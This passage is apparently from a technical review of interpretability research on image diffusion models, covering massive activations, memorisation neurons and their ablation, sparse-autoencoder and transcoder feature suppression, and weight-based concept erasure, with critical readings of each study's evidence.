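Turri and colleagues also looked at where in the picture the top channels are active. They divided the image tokens into two clusters by their values in 12 channels, then compared the clusters with a mask of the main subject from a separate segmentation network. In FLUX.2-klein, the overlap for the top channels (averaged over subject and background, with 1 as a perfect match) reached about 0.5 at the best layer. The bottom channels stayed near 0.2, and random channels fell in between. The top channels therefore respond to the layout of the picture, but this doesn't by itself show that the model uses them to create that layout.

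The transport experiment tests sufficiency. Turri and colleagues ran the model on a source prompt and a target prompt, starting from the same noise. At each timestep, they copied the top k channels of the image stream from the source run into the target run at the middle layers. They limited the copying to the region of the source's main subject, using a mask made from 12 channels.

The merged pictures typically showed the source's subject in the target's scene. Without the mask, the result was almost a copy of the source picture. This is strong evidence that the copied channels are enough to carry content.

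But the copied set is much larger than the name "massive activations" suggests. The best setting was k = 1,024 for every model except SANA1.5, where it was 512. FLUX.1-dev has 3,072 channels, so the experiment copied a third of them, though only two meet the 100-times criterion. With smaller k, the result stayed closer to the target. The truly massive channels may contribute very little, because copying a channel from one run to another barely changes it if its value is nearly the same for every prompt, although zeroing it is a severe disturbance.

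An appendix compares the top channels with equally many random or bottom ones, using the same type of mask. The table gives the similarity between the merged picture and the source picture, as measured by the image network DINO. In brackets is the product of the source and target similarities, which Turri and colleagues use to reward a balance between the two:

| Model | Random channels | Bottom channels | Top channels |
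|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 22.6 (14.8) | 34.0 (18.6) | 42.4 (20.1) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 36.7 (18.5) | 30.3 (17.4) | 61.4 (19.2) |
| FLUX.2-klein | 50.7 (19.1) | 51.2 (19.2) | 58.0 (19.1) |
| Qwen-Image | 4.9 (4.0) | 5.2 (4.5) | 48.6 (18.0) |
| SANA1.5 | 65.1 (16.0) | 61.8 (15.7) | 71.3 (15.7) |

Two unrelated pictures score roughly 3 to 6 on this scale, judging by the scores of near-copies of the source against the target. The top channels transferred the most of the source in every model, but Qwen-Image was the only model where the other channels transferred almost nothing. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, random channels transferred most of what the top channels did, and their combined scores were as good or better.

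Turri and colleagues describe the top channels as dominant across all models, but this description fits Qwen-Image much better than the other four. In those four, content seems to be spread over many channels, and copying a large enough share of almost any of them transfers it. Zeroing the bottom channels had little effect, yet copying them transferred much of the source's subject, so the ablation result did not prove that they lacked content.

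### The July 2026 follow-up

In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, Gan and colleagues repeat the SD3 win rates and the conclusion that massive activations have limited influence on content. But they changed detail guidance in a way that sits awkwardly with it. The new version multiplies the massive channels by a factor that depends on the timestep t, scaled to run from 1 (pure noise) to 0:

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(t − 0.5)))

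The factor is 0.99 at t = 0.9, 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.01 at t = 0.1, so the channels stay almost intact early on, when the picture's layout forms, and almost disappear by the end. The paper's stated reason is to preserve them "for global structure formation". If they do matter for that, they do more than add detail.

The follow-up also gives numbers for random channels, which the 2025 paper had shown only in pictures. On SD3 without CFG, guidance based on random channels raised the HPSv2.1 score from 21.8 to 23.4, while guidance based on the massive channels raised it to 28.7. Suppressing the massive channels by the same factor at every timestep gave 27.2. The massive channels are clearly more useful for guidance than random ones, though the comparison again matches the number of channels but not the size of the change.

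In their 2025 study of correspondence, Gan and colleagues described massive activations as nearly empty of local information. The follow-up finds, much as Turri and colleagues did, that they form structured maps across the picture, and it keeps these maps when it uses the transformer to analyse existing pictures. The harm to such analysis comes from the large constant that all tokens share. For example, if two tokens share a value of 44.5 in one channel and their remaining channels form orthogonal vectors of length 10, their cosine similarity is still 0.95.

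Gan and colleagues reduce this constant by using the model's own normalisation layers and add the maps back at a normal scale. On SPair-71k, a test of matching object parts between pictures, the share of correctly matched points rose from 29.9% to 64.7%. The gain in labelling every pixel by category was smaller, from 48.8 to 54.9 on a 100-point overlap score. *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections* (2026), from another team, also found that suppressing massive activations helped much less with pixel labelling, and suggests that a trained output layer can compensate for them. Channels that are essential for one use of the network can therefore interfere with another.

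Neither team has answered the other directly. Turri and colleagues cite the October 2025 paper and present their account as reconciling earlier views, but they did not repeat its single-block test. The July 2026 follow-up does not cite Turri and colleagues.

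## Memorisation neurons: a behaviour that stops and can return

Copying is easier to measure than the effects of massive activations, which are hard to settle partly because no score cleanly separates an image's detail from its content. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines memorisation as a model's tendency to reproduce training images or near-identical variants. In the verbatim form, a prompt produces almost exactly the same training image from any starting noise. After an ablation, a researcher can compare the output with the original to check whether the model still copies it.

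Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 captions from its training data that trigger copying. Of these, 112 produce verbatim copies. The other 388 produce template copies, which repeat a layout or object but vary other parts, such as the pattern on a phone case.

The usual score comes from SSCD, a network for detecting copied images. It turns each image into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the generated image and the training image. Researchers usually count a generated image as a copy if its score is above 0.7.

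### How NeMo selects neurons

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, introduced NeMo, which they describe as the first method to trace individual memorised images to single neurons. It searches the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the U-Net. Each of these layers computes

Q = zW_Q, K = yW_K, V = yW_V

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here z holds the image features and y is the text embedding, which has one vector per text token. The queries Q and keys K determine how much each image position takes from each token, and the values V are what it takes. A neuron in NeMo is one coordinate of the value vectors, so it is a channel with one activation per text token instead of one per image position. Because V depends only on the text, a neuron's activations are the same for every noise seed and, in an ordinary run, at every timestep.

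Hintersdorf and colleagues measure memorisation quickly by running only the first denoising step and subtracting the starting noise from the predicted noise. The result varies with the starting noise for an ordinary prompt but stays much the same for a memorised one, because the model is already heading towards one particular image. They compare results from different seeds using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. A prompt counts as memorised if the highest similarity between any two results reaches 0.428, the mean plus one standard deviation for 50,000 ordinary captions.

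NeMo then builds a set of candidates. For each neuron it computes

z-score = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the neuron's average absolute activation for the memorised prompt, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary prompts. It zeroes every neuron whose z-score is above 5 in absolute value. If the memorisation score is still too high, it lowers this cutoff by 0.25 and tries again. It also adds the neurons with the highest activations in each layer, one more per layer in each round, because a neuron that varies a lot on ordinary prompts may never get a high z-score.

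The refinement stage removes unnecessary candidate neurons. NeMo switches one layer's candidates back on and keeps the rest at zero. If the memorisation score stays below the threshold, it drops that layer's candidates from the set. It then tests each remaining neuron in the same way. This reduced the median set size from 26.5 neurons to 4 for verbatim prompts, and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts.

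### What the removal changed

Hintersdorf and colleagues generated finished images with new noise seeds, with and without the selected neurons. As a control, they zeroed equally many random neurons in the same layers. The table gives median values:

| Prompts | Neurons set to zero | Similarity to the training image | Similarity to the intact model's image | Match with the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
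| verbatim | none | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| verbatim | 4 random | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| verbatim | 4 selected | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| template | none | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| template | 21 random | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| template | 21 selected | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

For verbatim prompts, the effect is large and fairly specific. The copies mostly disappeared, but the images still matched their prompts. The images also varied more between seeds, with their similarity falling from 0.99 to 0.16. Zeroing up to 750 of the neurons NeMo found did not noticeably reduce image quality on ordinary prompts. The random control isn't matched for the size of the disturbance, but general damage is an unlikely explanation because the images still matched their prompts.

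The template results are harder to interpret. Similarity to the training image was only 0.04 before the ablation, so it had almost no room to fall. The other similarity score shows that the image generated after the ablation differs from the one generated before it, but the new image may still contain the copied part.

### What a single neuron can mean

NeMo's final set contained only one neuron for 28 of the verbatim prompts (a quarter of them) and five or fewer for two thirds of the verbatim prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that single neurons are often "responsible for memorizing particular training samples".

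The refinement stage makes the count easy to misread. Suppose that copying depends on two neurons, A and B:

| Copying requires | A removed | B removed | Both removed | NeMo's final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both A and B | stops | stops | stops | one of them |
| either A or B | continues | continues | stops | both |

In the first case, NeMo switches A back on. Copying is still blocked because B is at zero, so NeMo drops A. This leaves only B, although A was just as necessary. A set of one neuron therefore shows that removing that neuron is enough to interrupt copying, but the rest of the network may still be involved.

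One of these neurons also seems unlikely to store an image, because each has 768 weights for the text input, whereas the compressed image that the U-Net produces has 16,384 numbers. Two neurons in the first value layer, numbers 25 and 221, together account for 17% of the verbatim prompts, or about 19 images. Neuron 25 is related to depicting people and neuron 221 to podcast covers. They look more like switches shared by similar prompts than stores of particular images.

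Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out. Their comparison with other methods supports this view. Adding four random tokens to a verbatim prompt, with every neuron left on, also lowered the similarity to 0.09. This changes only the prompt, so the drop in similarity does not show that the image is gone from the model.

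### The challenge from *Finding Dori*

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing the neurons also removes the image. Its six authors include all five who wrote *Finding NeMo*, so the challenge comes largely from the team that developed the method.

They used a stricter score, the share of memorised images that the model copies in at least one of ten attempts. It was 98% in the intact model and 20% with NeMo's neurons set to zero, so the model still copied some images even with the original prompts. A median over seeds can hide this, because it stays low if the model copies an image only once in ten attempts.

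Copies can also return after the removal when the text embedding differs from the original prompt's. The share rose to 99% with such embeddings. A later version of the paper, *Finding DoRI* (2026), added 32 images memorised by Stable Diffusion 2.0, for which the share rose from 6% to 100%.

These figures alone don't prove that the image remained in the network. A text embedding has 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the compressed image, so it could in principle supply the image itself. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues applied the same procedure to images that the model had not memorised. At most 2% of these passed the copying threshold, and the typical similarity was 0.48. With much more effort, they could also make the model produce images it had not memorised, so the difference is one of degree. Still, the gap between 2% and 99% is good evidence that the network retained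 something specific to the memorised images.

### Evidence from activations and weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation isn't local: no small set of weights contains a given image. They collected 100 embeddings that all produce the same memorised image and compared them with the embeddings of 100 prompts for different memorised images. If each image were stored in its own small set of weights, activations from the first group should resemble one another more than those from the second.

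In the seven value layers that NeMo searches, the activations differed about as much within the first group as within the second. This result was almost inevitable, because value activations depend only on the text embedding, and the 100 embeddings were far apart. The comparison shows that many inputs lead to the same image, but it does not show where the network stores the information needed to generate that image.

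Their analysis of the other layers is more informative and points partly the other way. In layers that work directly on image features, activations differed considerably more between different images than between embeddings for the same image, and this gap widened in deeper layers. Kowalczuk and colleagues regard this as expected, since different images need different activations, and they emphasise that activations for the same image still differed greatly. But the pattern would also be expected if different embeddings for an image led to a shared internal state. All these measurements come from the first denoising step, when the image has barely begun to form, so the activations may become more alike later.

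To compare weights, they ran NeMo separately on each embedding and measured the overlap between the selected sets as a share of their union. They did the same for Wanda, a method that removes individual weights.

| Method | Overlap between embeddings for the same image |
|---|---|
| NeMo, first layer | about 0.6 |
| NeMo, other six layers | above 0.8 |
| Wanda, most layers | below 0.6 |

The high overlap in NeMo's other layers is partly an artefact. When NeMo selects no neurons in a layer for either embedding, the score is 1 by definition, and this is typical in layers two, six and seven. The first layer, where it finds most of its neurons, is a better test. An overlap of 0.6 is far above what two small random sets would have, so the selections are not arbitrary. But the overlap was about the same for prompts that produce different images, so these neurons don't seem to be specific to one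 image.

The activation and weight comparisons use 100 embeddings but only one memorised image. Other images may behave differently, especially since NeMo's sets range from one neuron to hundreds.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also cite the result of retraining the whole network, which reduced the share of recoverable images to 2%. This is weak evidence about where a memorised image is stored, because changing every weight would also work if the image depended on only a few of them.

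### A changed title and a missing caveat

The 2025 version was subtitled *Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Not Local*. The ICML 2026 version is called *Discovery of Retained Images in Diffusion Models*, which describes the experiment but leaves out the conclusion about locality.

The text, by contrast, came to make a stronger claim against locality. The earlier conclusion stated that the paper did not claim that every form of locality "can be definitively ruled out". The ICML conclusion omits this sentence and states that locality fails to hold on closer examination. The ICML appendix is inconsistent, since its limitations section allows for signs of locality in other components, while a later heading states that there is no locality in the network. The lay summary on the ICML page for *Finding DoRI* makes the strongest claim, describing the images as "spread out everywhere".

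The earlier caveat fits the evidence better. The experiments show that the memorised images are not stored in NeMo's neurons and that searching for a storage location by activation gives inconsistent results, but such a location could still exist.

### Needed on one route

A hypothetical network shows how both papers' main measurements can be correct. Neuron N₁ responds to the original prompt, and neuron N₂ responds to a different text embedding. If either neuron is active, a later layer reproduces a stored training image.

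| Removed | Original prompt | Different embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | copy | copy |
| N₁ | no copy | copy |
| N₁ and N₂ | no copy | no copy |
| the later layer's stored image | no copy | no copy |

The ablation shows that N₁ is necessary for copying on the original prompt. N₁ is not necessary on the other input, and it contains none of the image. Removing both neurons stops the copying on every input in the table but leaves the image in the later layer, where a third route might still reach it. The last two rows look identical, so these outputs don't show whether a route was blocked or the image was deleted.

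An ablation result therefore always depends on the inputs tested. Hintersdorf and colleagues used new noise seeds, which test whether a result holds from different starting noise but not whether it holds for different text. Munigety found a milder form of this dependence with rephrased sentences in GPT-2 small.

### Redundancy, compensation and other routes

Several arrangements inside a network can make an ablation look less effective than it should, and memorisation provides evidence for at least two of them.

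Redundancy means that several parts do the same job in the same run. NeMo's refinement stage tests for this almost directly. It keeps a neuron only if switching it back on, while the rest of the set stays at zero, restores the sign of copying. In a final set of four neurons, each is therefore roughly enough on its own to sustain the copying. About a third of template prompts have sets of 50 or more neurons, and zeroing one neuron at a time would miss all of them.

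Compensation means that a part changes its activity because another part is missing, like channel C in the invented tree network. The memorisation experiments don't establish that compensation occurs. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that zeroing neurons in the convolutional layers didn't stop copying, although they believe these layers help to draw the copy. Other convolutional channels may take over, or they may have already carried the same information. Researchers would need to measure the remaining channels before and after the removal to distinguish these explanations.

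Alternative routes differ from both because they depend on the input. After NeMo removed the memorisation neurons, the original prompt usually failed to reproduce the memorised image, so nothing else in the network compensated for the loss in those runs. Other embeddings still reproduced the image by activating neurons that the original prompt did not rely on.

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested how many such routes there are by applying NeMo repeatedly, each time to an embedding that still worked after the previous removal. Removing the newly found neurons reduced the share of copied images to 18% in the first round and to zero by the fourth. But after each of these rounds, another embedding brought the share back to at least 99%. In some cases NeMo eventually stopped detecting memorisation, even though the model was still producing the copy. The researchers explain that pruning removes only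 one route to the internal state that produces the image. If so, an image could still have a definite location further along the route.

### Partial copies that remain

Even when an ablation stops verbatim copying, part of the training image may still appear in the output. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods handle this local memorisation much worse than copies of the whole image.

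In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured copying after neuron removal. They generated five images for each of the 500 prompts, used a segmentation network to separate each image into foreground and background, and compared the whole image and each part with 498 training images. An image counts as a verbatim copy if the whole matches, a foreground copy if only the foreground matches, and a background copy if only the background matches.

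Most of the tested methods, including NeMo, eliminated over 90% of verbatim copies and most background copies, but foreground copies persisted. This matters for the research's original purpose because a copied object or face is usually a greater privacy or copyright problem than a copied background.

Some of the remaining foreground copies may have been verbatim copies before the ablation. If an ablation changes the background but not the main object, a verbatim copy becomes a foreground copy. That would be only a partial success, but it would count as a complete one under a score for whole-image copying.

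Di and colleagues also found that one prompt can reproduce several training images. With 20 images per prompt, some prompts matched as many as 17 different training images. They therefore grouped similar prompts into 12 clusters and removed all the neurons that NeMo had found for any prompt in a cluster. This raised the average score from 0.74 to 0.83, on a scale where eliminating a copy earns up to 2 points. Some verbatim copies remained, and prompts still matched several training images.

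Whether foreground copies persist depends on the similarity measure. Di and colleagues used a version of the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure. Kowalczuk and colleagues separated foreground from background in the same way but measured similarity with SSCD. They used only the 388 template images and compared each output with its own original. Before the removal, 14% of these images had a copied foreground, and after it, none did with the original prompts.

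Both results are open to doubt. In the SSCD comparison, two columns that should both give whole-image similarity after NeMo show 0.23 and 0.09, which suggests that they come from different runs or calculations. The structural index could be too high if the mask turns everything outside the foreground black, because those black areas match automatically. This can't explain all of the foreground copies, since Di and colleagues found little memorisation with the same measure when they ran the 500 prompts through Stable Diffusion 3. Scoring one set of ablated images with both measures, and checking the disagreements by eye, would show how much of the foreground is still copied after NeMo.

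## Removing learned features and model weights

Channels often serve several purposes. For example, one of the neurons that NeMo zeroed to stop copying is related to depicting people in general, so zeroing it could also alter pictures that aren't copies. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by instead removing individual weights or directions that run across many channels.

### Directions instead of channels

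*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders. It holds that a network represents far more concepts than it has channels, that each concept has its own direction (a fixed pattern of values across the channels), and that only a few concepts are active at once. If so, a single channel helps represent many concepts.

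Suppose a layer has two channels, the direction for "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), and the direction for "car" is (0.8, −0.6). If cat has a strength of 5 and car a strength of 10, the activation is

5 · (0.6, 0.8) + 10 · (0.8, −0.6) = (11, −2)

A later layer can recover a concept's strength by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, channel by channel, and adding the results:

| Intervention | Activation | Cat | Car |
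|---|---|---|---|
| none | (11, −2) | 5 | 10 |
| zero channel 1 | (0, −2) | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| zero channel 2 | (11, 0) | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| subtract 5 × the cat direction | (8, −6) | 0 | 10 |

Zeroing channel 1 ruins both concepts, and zeroing channel 2 weakens the car and strengthens the cat. Only the subtraction removes the cat and leaves the car intact.

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. For each activation a, its encoder computes a value zᵢ for every feature, and most of these values are zero. Its decoder holds a direction dᵢ for each feature. Removing feature i means computing

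a′ = a − zᵢ · dᵢ

at every position, with the value of zᵢ at that position. Zero is a safer replacement value here than it is for many channels, because a feature is normally at zero on most inputs.

In the example, subtracting the cat leaves the other concept unchanged because their directions are at right angles. Two channels have room for only two such directions. If a third concept, "boat", had the direction (1, 0), subtracting the cat would also lower the boat's strength by 3. Tinaz and colleagues trained autoencoders with 5,120 features on layers with 1,280 channels, so many of the features' directions must overlap.

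A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feedforward layer's output from the layer's input, as a sum of a few learned directions. It therefore describes the layer's computation, not just its activations. To remove a feature, the researcher replaces the layer with the transcoder and leaves that feature's direction out of the sum.

### What the autoencoder misses

No autoencoder reproduces its input exactly. The activation is the sum of the features, a constant and an error e:

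a = Σ zᵢ · dᵢ + b + e

The error can be large. In the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues' autoencoders explained 51% to 63% of the activation variance in the prompted pass. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained single autoencoders on whole sequences of timesteps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. These explained 47% or 58% of the variance, depending on the design.

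If the researcher edits the feature values and passes the decoded result to the next layer, this also deletes the error e. Suppose e accounts for 43% of the variance and the feature under test for 2%. If the two are uncorrelated, the intervention removes 45% of the variance, nearly all of it unrelated to the feature.

Subtracting the feature from the original activation, as in the formula for a′, avoids this problem because it keeps e. Tinaz and colleagues edit the activations directly for this reason. A researcher who uses the decoded activation instead can compare the ablated run with a run that uses the autoencoder but removes no features, so that both runs lack e.

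Keeping the error also has a drawback. If the autoencoder captured only part of the network's representation of cats, the rest may be in e, and the image may still contain a cat after every cat feature is removed.

### Suppressing features in FLUX.1

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1-schnell, which generates a picture in four steps. The transcoders cover the image and text streams of the first 16 blocks, and each has 49,152 features for 3,072 channels.

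Mazur and colleagues start by browsing for a feature or comparing two prompts to find one, then trace which earlier features feed it. An earlier feature's contribution is its current value multiplied by a weight computed by a backward pass through the network. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scale fixed at their values for that prompt, so the contributions add up exactly. The resulting attribution graph is a hypothesis about the mechanism, which they test by changing the features during generation. They inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, so the published cases are not a random sample.

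The experiments change a feature by multiplying its value by a factor α. A factor of 0 would ablate the feature, but the "suppression" experiments use factors between −10 and −80. The layer's output changes by (α − 1) · zᵢ · dᵢ, so at α = −80 the change is 81 times as large as the change from removing the feature. These experiments show what happens when a feature pushes hard in the opposite direction, and a feature could have a visible effect in them even if removing it had none.

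One case study concerns prompts such as "a white stop sign", for which the model tends to draw a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed an image-stream feature that responds to red regions, either alone or with three text-stream features. They chose these three companions in four ways and ran eight prompts with 30 seeds each, always at α = −80. One annotator compared each altered picture with the original without knowing which condition had produced it:

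| Companions of the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention at all | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| none | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

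Of the four rules, the contrast rule is the closest to ranking by effect size. It removed the red almost completely and would have scored best if measured only by a colour detector, but it destroyed the object in three quarters of the pictures. Some of that damage may come from the size of the disturbance, because although all four rules select three features, multiplying by −80 changes a strongly active feature far more than a weakly active one.

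The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant. The graph-based set destroyed fewer objects, but the gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures. The test also used only eight prompts, and the graph-based set destroyed the object for all 30 seeds of one of them, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", which accounts for most of its roughly 33 such failures. The vision-language model found larger advantages for the graph in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but no human rated those pictures.

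In another case study, Mazur and colleagues found an image-stream feature in layer 11 that responds to reflections. Suppressing it at α = −30 removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures. As a control, they suppressed two features of the same layer with only about 1% of its influence in the graph, and all 85 pictures stayed unchanged. This suggests that swapping in the transcoder doesn't visibly alter the picture by itself, even though the image-stream transcoders miss 4% to 30% of the variance of their layers' output. The test is a weaker control for the size of the disturbance, because a feature can have little influence simply by being nearly inactive.

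### Timing

The same features can have a large effect early in generation and none later. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a group of text-stream features for "cat" at α = −30, either in the first two of the four steps or in the last two. They used 12 prompts and three seeds, and three annotators labelled the pictures blind. By majority vote, early suppression removed the cat in 26 of 36 pictures and late suppression in none.

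In their graphs, the text stream's share of the influence on image-stream features fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, which suggests a reason for the late null result. By then the partly finished picture already contains a cat, and the network can use that information instead of the text. The null result therefore concerns only text-stream features, and image-stream features for cats might still matter at that point.

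Tinaz and colleagues divided the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into an early stage (the first 40%), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final one. They intervened in the bottleneck in two ways. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added its feature directions there and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a direction such as "cartoon" everywhere. The style scores come from CLIP, and the last row gives LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical pictures:

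| Result | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| object in the chosen quarter (25% by chance) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| picture became more similar to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| average gain in similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| visible change from the style intervention | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

(Their text swaps the early and final success rates for style. The figures here follow their table.)

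Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the early stage fixes the layout, the middle stage can still change the style, and the final stage affects only minor texture. The style scores fit this reading. Style interventions in the early stage changed the picture a lot without producing the intended style, and those in the final stage barely changed the picture. The final stage's 78% success rate looks high only because any gain in similarity, however small, counts as a success.

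In the layout experiment, the early interventions may have worked better partly because they were stronger. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Higher strength in the middle stage probably wouldn't have helped much, since 400 already distorted the pictures without moving the objects. The cat experiment used the same strength early and late, so it is cleaner evidence that timing matters.

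Tinaz and colleagues suspect that they needed such strong edits early on because information bypassed them through the skip connections and the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance. The skip connections are a plausible cause, but the unprompted pass is less convincing because guidance magnifies a change that occurs only in the prompted pass.

These experiments also provide more evidence of sufficiency than of necessity. The style interventions only add directions. The printed formula for the layout interventions subtracts each feature's direction once outside the chosen quarter, regardless of the feature's value there. An exact ablation would set the feature to zero by subtracting its value, zᵢ, times the direction.

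### Features behind social bias

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (CVPR 2025) looks for features that drive gender, age and race bias in Stable Diffusion and P2, a diffusion model that takes no prompt. The method collects activations from sample images, converts them into sparse-autoencoder features, scores each feature with gradient-based attribution, and intervenes on the highest-scoring ones.

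A plain gradient can miss an important feature. Suppose a readout R rises with a feature's value z up to z = 1 and then stays flat. At z = 3 the gradient is zero, although removing the feature would lower R by 1. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, corrects this by averaging the gradient while all features grow together from zero to their actual values:

score of feature i = zᵢ × average of ∂R/∂zᵢ along the way

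In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the loss from removal.

Scores can still be misleading when features are redundant. If R is the sum of two features, capped at 1, and both features have a value of 1, each gets a score of 0.5, but removing either one alone leaves R at 1. A high score is therefore a reason to ablate a feature, but it doesn't show that removing the feature will change R.

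According to the study, its features are consistent across timesteps, so researchers need to select them only once per model. Other researchers handle time in different ways. Tinaz and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each timestep, Mazur and colleagues give the timestep to the transcoder as an extra input, and Yeung and colleagues learn features that span the whole generation. If a feature's direction changes between timesteps, subtracting one fixed direction throughout will remove the feature well at some steps and poorly at others.

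### Removing weights

Each weight in a linear layer scales one input channel's contribution to one output, so zeroing a channel has the same effect on that layer as zeroing every weight applied to it. If a channel contributes to both cats and cars, removing individual weights could in principle remove its contribution to cats and keep its contribution to cars. Removing a weight affects every input and timestep, whereas a hook can be limited to some of them.

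Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate how much each weight contributes to a concept. They start from a score J that measures how well the model generates the concept c. Removing a small set S of weights changes the score by approximately

J(before) − J(after) ≈ Σ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ, summed over the weights in S

This is the same product of value and gradient as before, with weights in place of activations, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. Nguyen and colleagues tested the approximation by removing small random sets of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times, and the predicted changes correlated well with the actual changes. The approximation may be less accurate for the weights they later remove, because those are the most extreme.

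To erase a concept, they define J as the squared difference between the noise predictions with the concept's prompt and with an empty prompt. They then zero the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores. They generated 500 pictures for each of ten object classes and checked them with an image classifier. Averaged over the ten erasures, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 1.8% on the erased class and to 71.2% on the other nine.

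Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a concept is localised in a small number of weights. The removal is selective, but it still caused a loss of seven points elsewhere, and almost 14 when they erased garbage trucks. They compare their method with other erasure methods but not with removing random weights, so how much of the effect comes from general damage to the model is unknown. Erasing one painter's style could also affect similar styles, such as Rembrandt's and Caravaggio's. They suggest that some weights serve several concepts, so mixed units evidently remain a problem even at the level of single weights.

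Adversarial prompts are a harder test. Two attacks that search for a prompt to bring back the erased object succeeded in 40% and 48% of cases for churches, and in 46% and 56% for parachutes. Nguyen and colleagues cite these results in favour of localisation, because several other erasure methods did worse. But when a concept returns this often, the edit has probably blocked the usual route to it without removing the information, as with memorised images.

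The method also finds weights with negative scores, whose removal should strengthen a concept. For these, J is instead the negative training loss on five real pictures of the object. Removing the most negative weights raised accuracy on cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6% and on chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. Accuracy on other classes fell by 0.4 to 4.0 points.

They describe these weights as suppressing knowledge, which may be an overstatement. The gradient of the loss is rarely exactly zero, so almost every weight has a positive or negative score, even in a network with no mechanism for suppression. Zeroing the weights whose removal most reduces the loss on five pictures resembles crude training on those pictures.

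Mazur and colleagues offer more specific evidence of suppression. When the prompt asks for a dog, one text-stream feature has negative connections to cat features. Suppressing the dog features at α = −60 produced a cat in one of 36 pictures, and suppressing that text-stream feature alone produced none. Suppressing both together, at lower strengths of −20 and −30, produced a cat in 13 of 36, an effect that testing either alone would have missed.

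### Dependence on the training run

An autoencoder retrained from different random starting weights learns different features, so a removed feature may be an artifact of the autoencoder rather than part of the network under study.

Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These networks turn images into vectors and don't generate images, so the result applies to diffusion models only by analogy.

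Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. A matching procedure gave every feature one partner in each of the other four autoencoders, making the directions of partners as similar as possible overall. Li then subtracted a feature from the activations and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output, and did the same for its partner, which gave a change δ′. The error is

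ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as the original change.

| Encoder and layer | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41.3% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 69.9% | 57.5% |

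No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. The agreement is therefore real, but it varies greatly between settings.

In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 feature pairs failed even though their directions matched closely in both encoder and decoder. Features that point the same way can still be active on different parts of an image. Few of the failures can be explained by one autoencoder splitting a feature into several. Even using a fitted combination of all the features in the second autoencoder raised the number of passes in layer 6 only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

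An ablation is still valid after a failed match, because a researcher can measure the effect of subtracting a vector regardless of where the vector came from. But the failed match casts doubt on the claim that the network itself contains a "cat feature" as a distinct unit, since another training run might divide the same activations differently.

Reconstruction error could make the problem worse in diffusion models. Li's autoencoders left 4.5% to 10.5% of the variance unexplained, while those for the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 left 37% to 49%. When an autoencoder captures little more than half of the variance, the part it captures can probably vary more.

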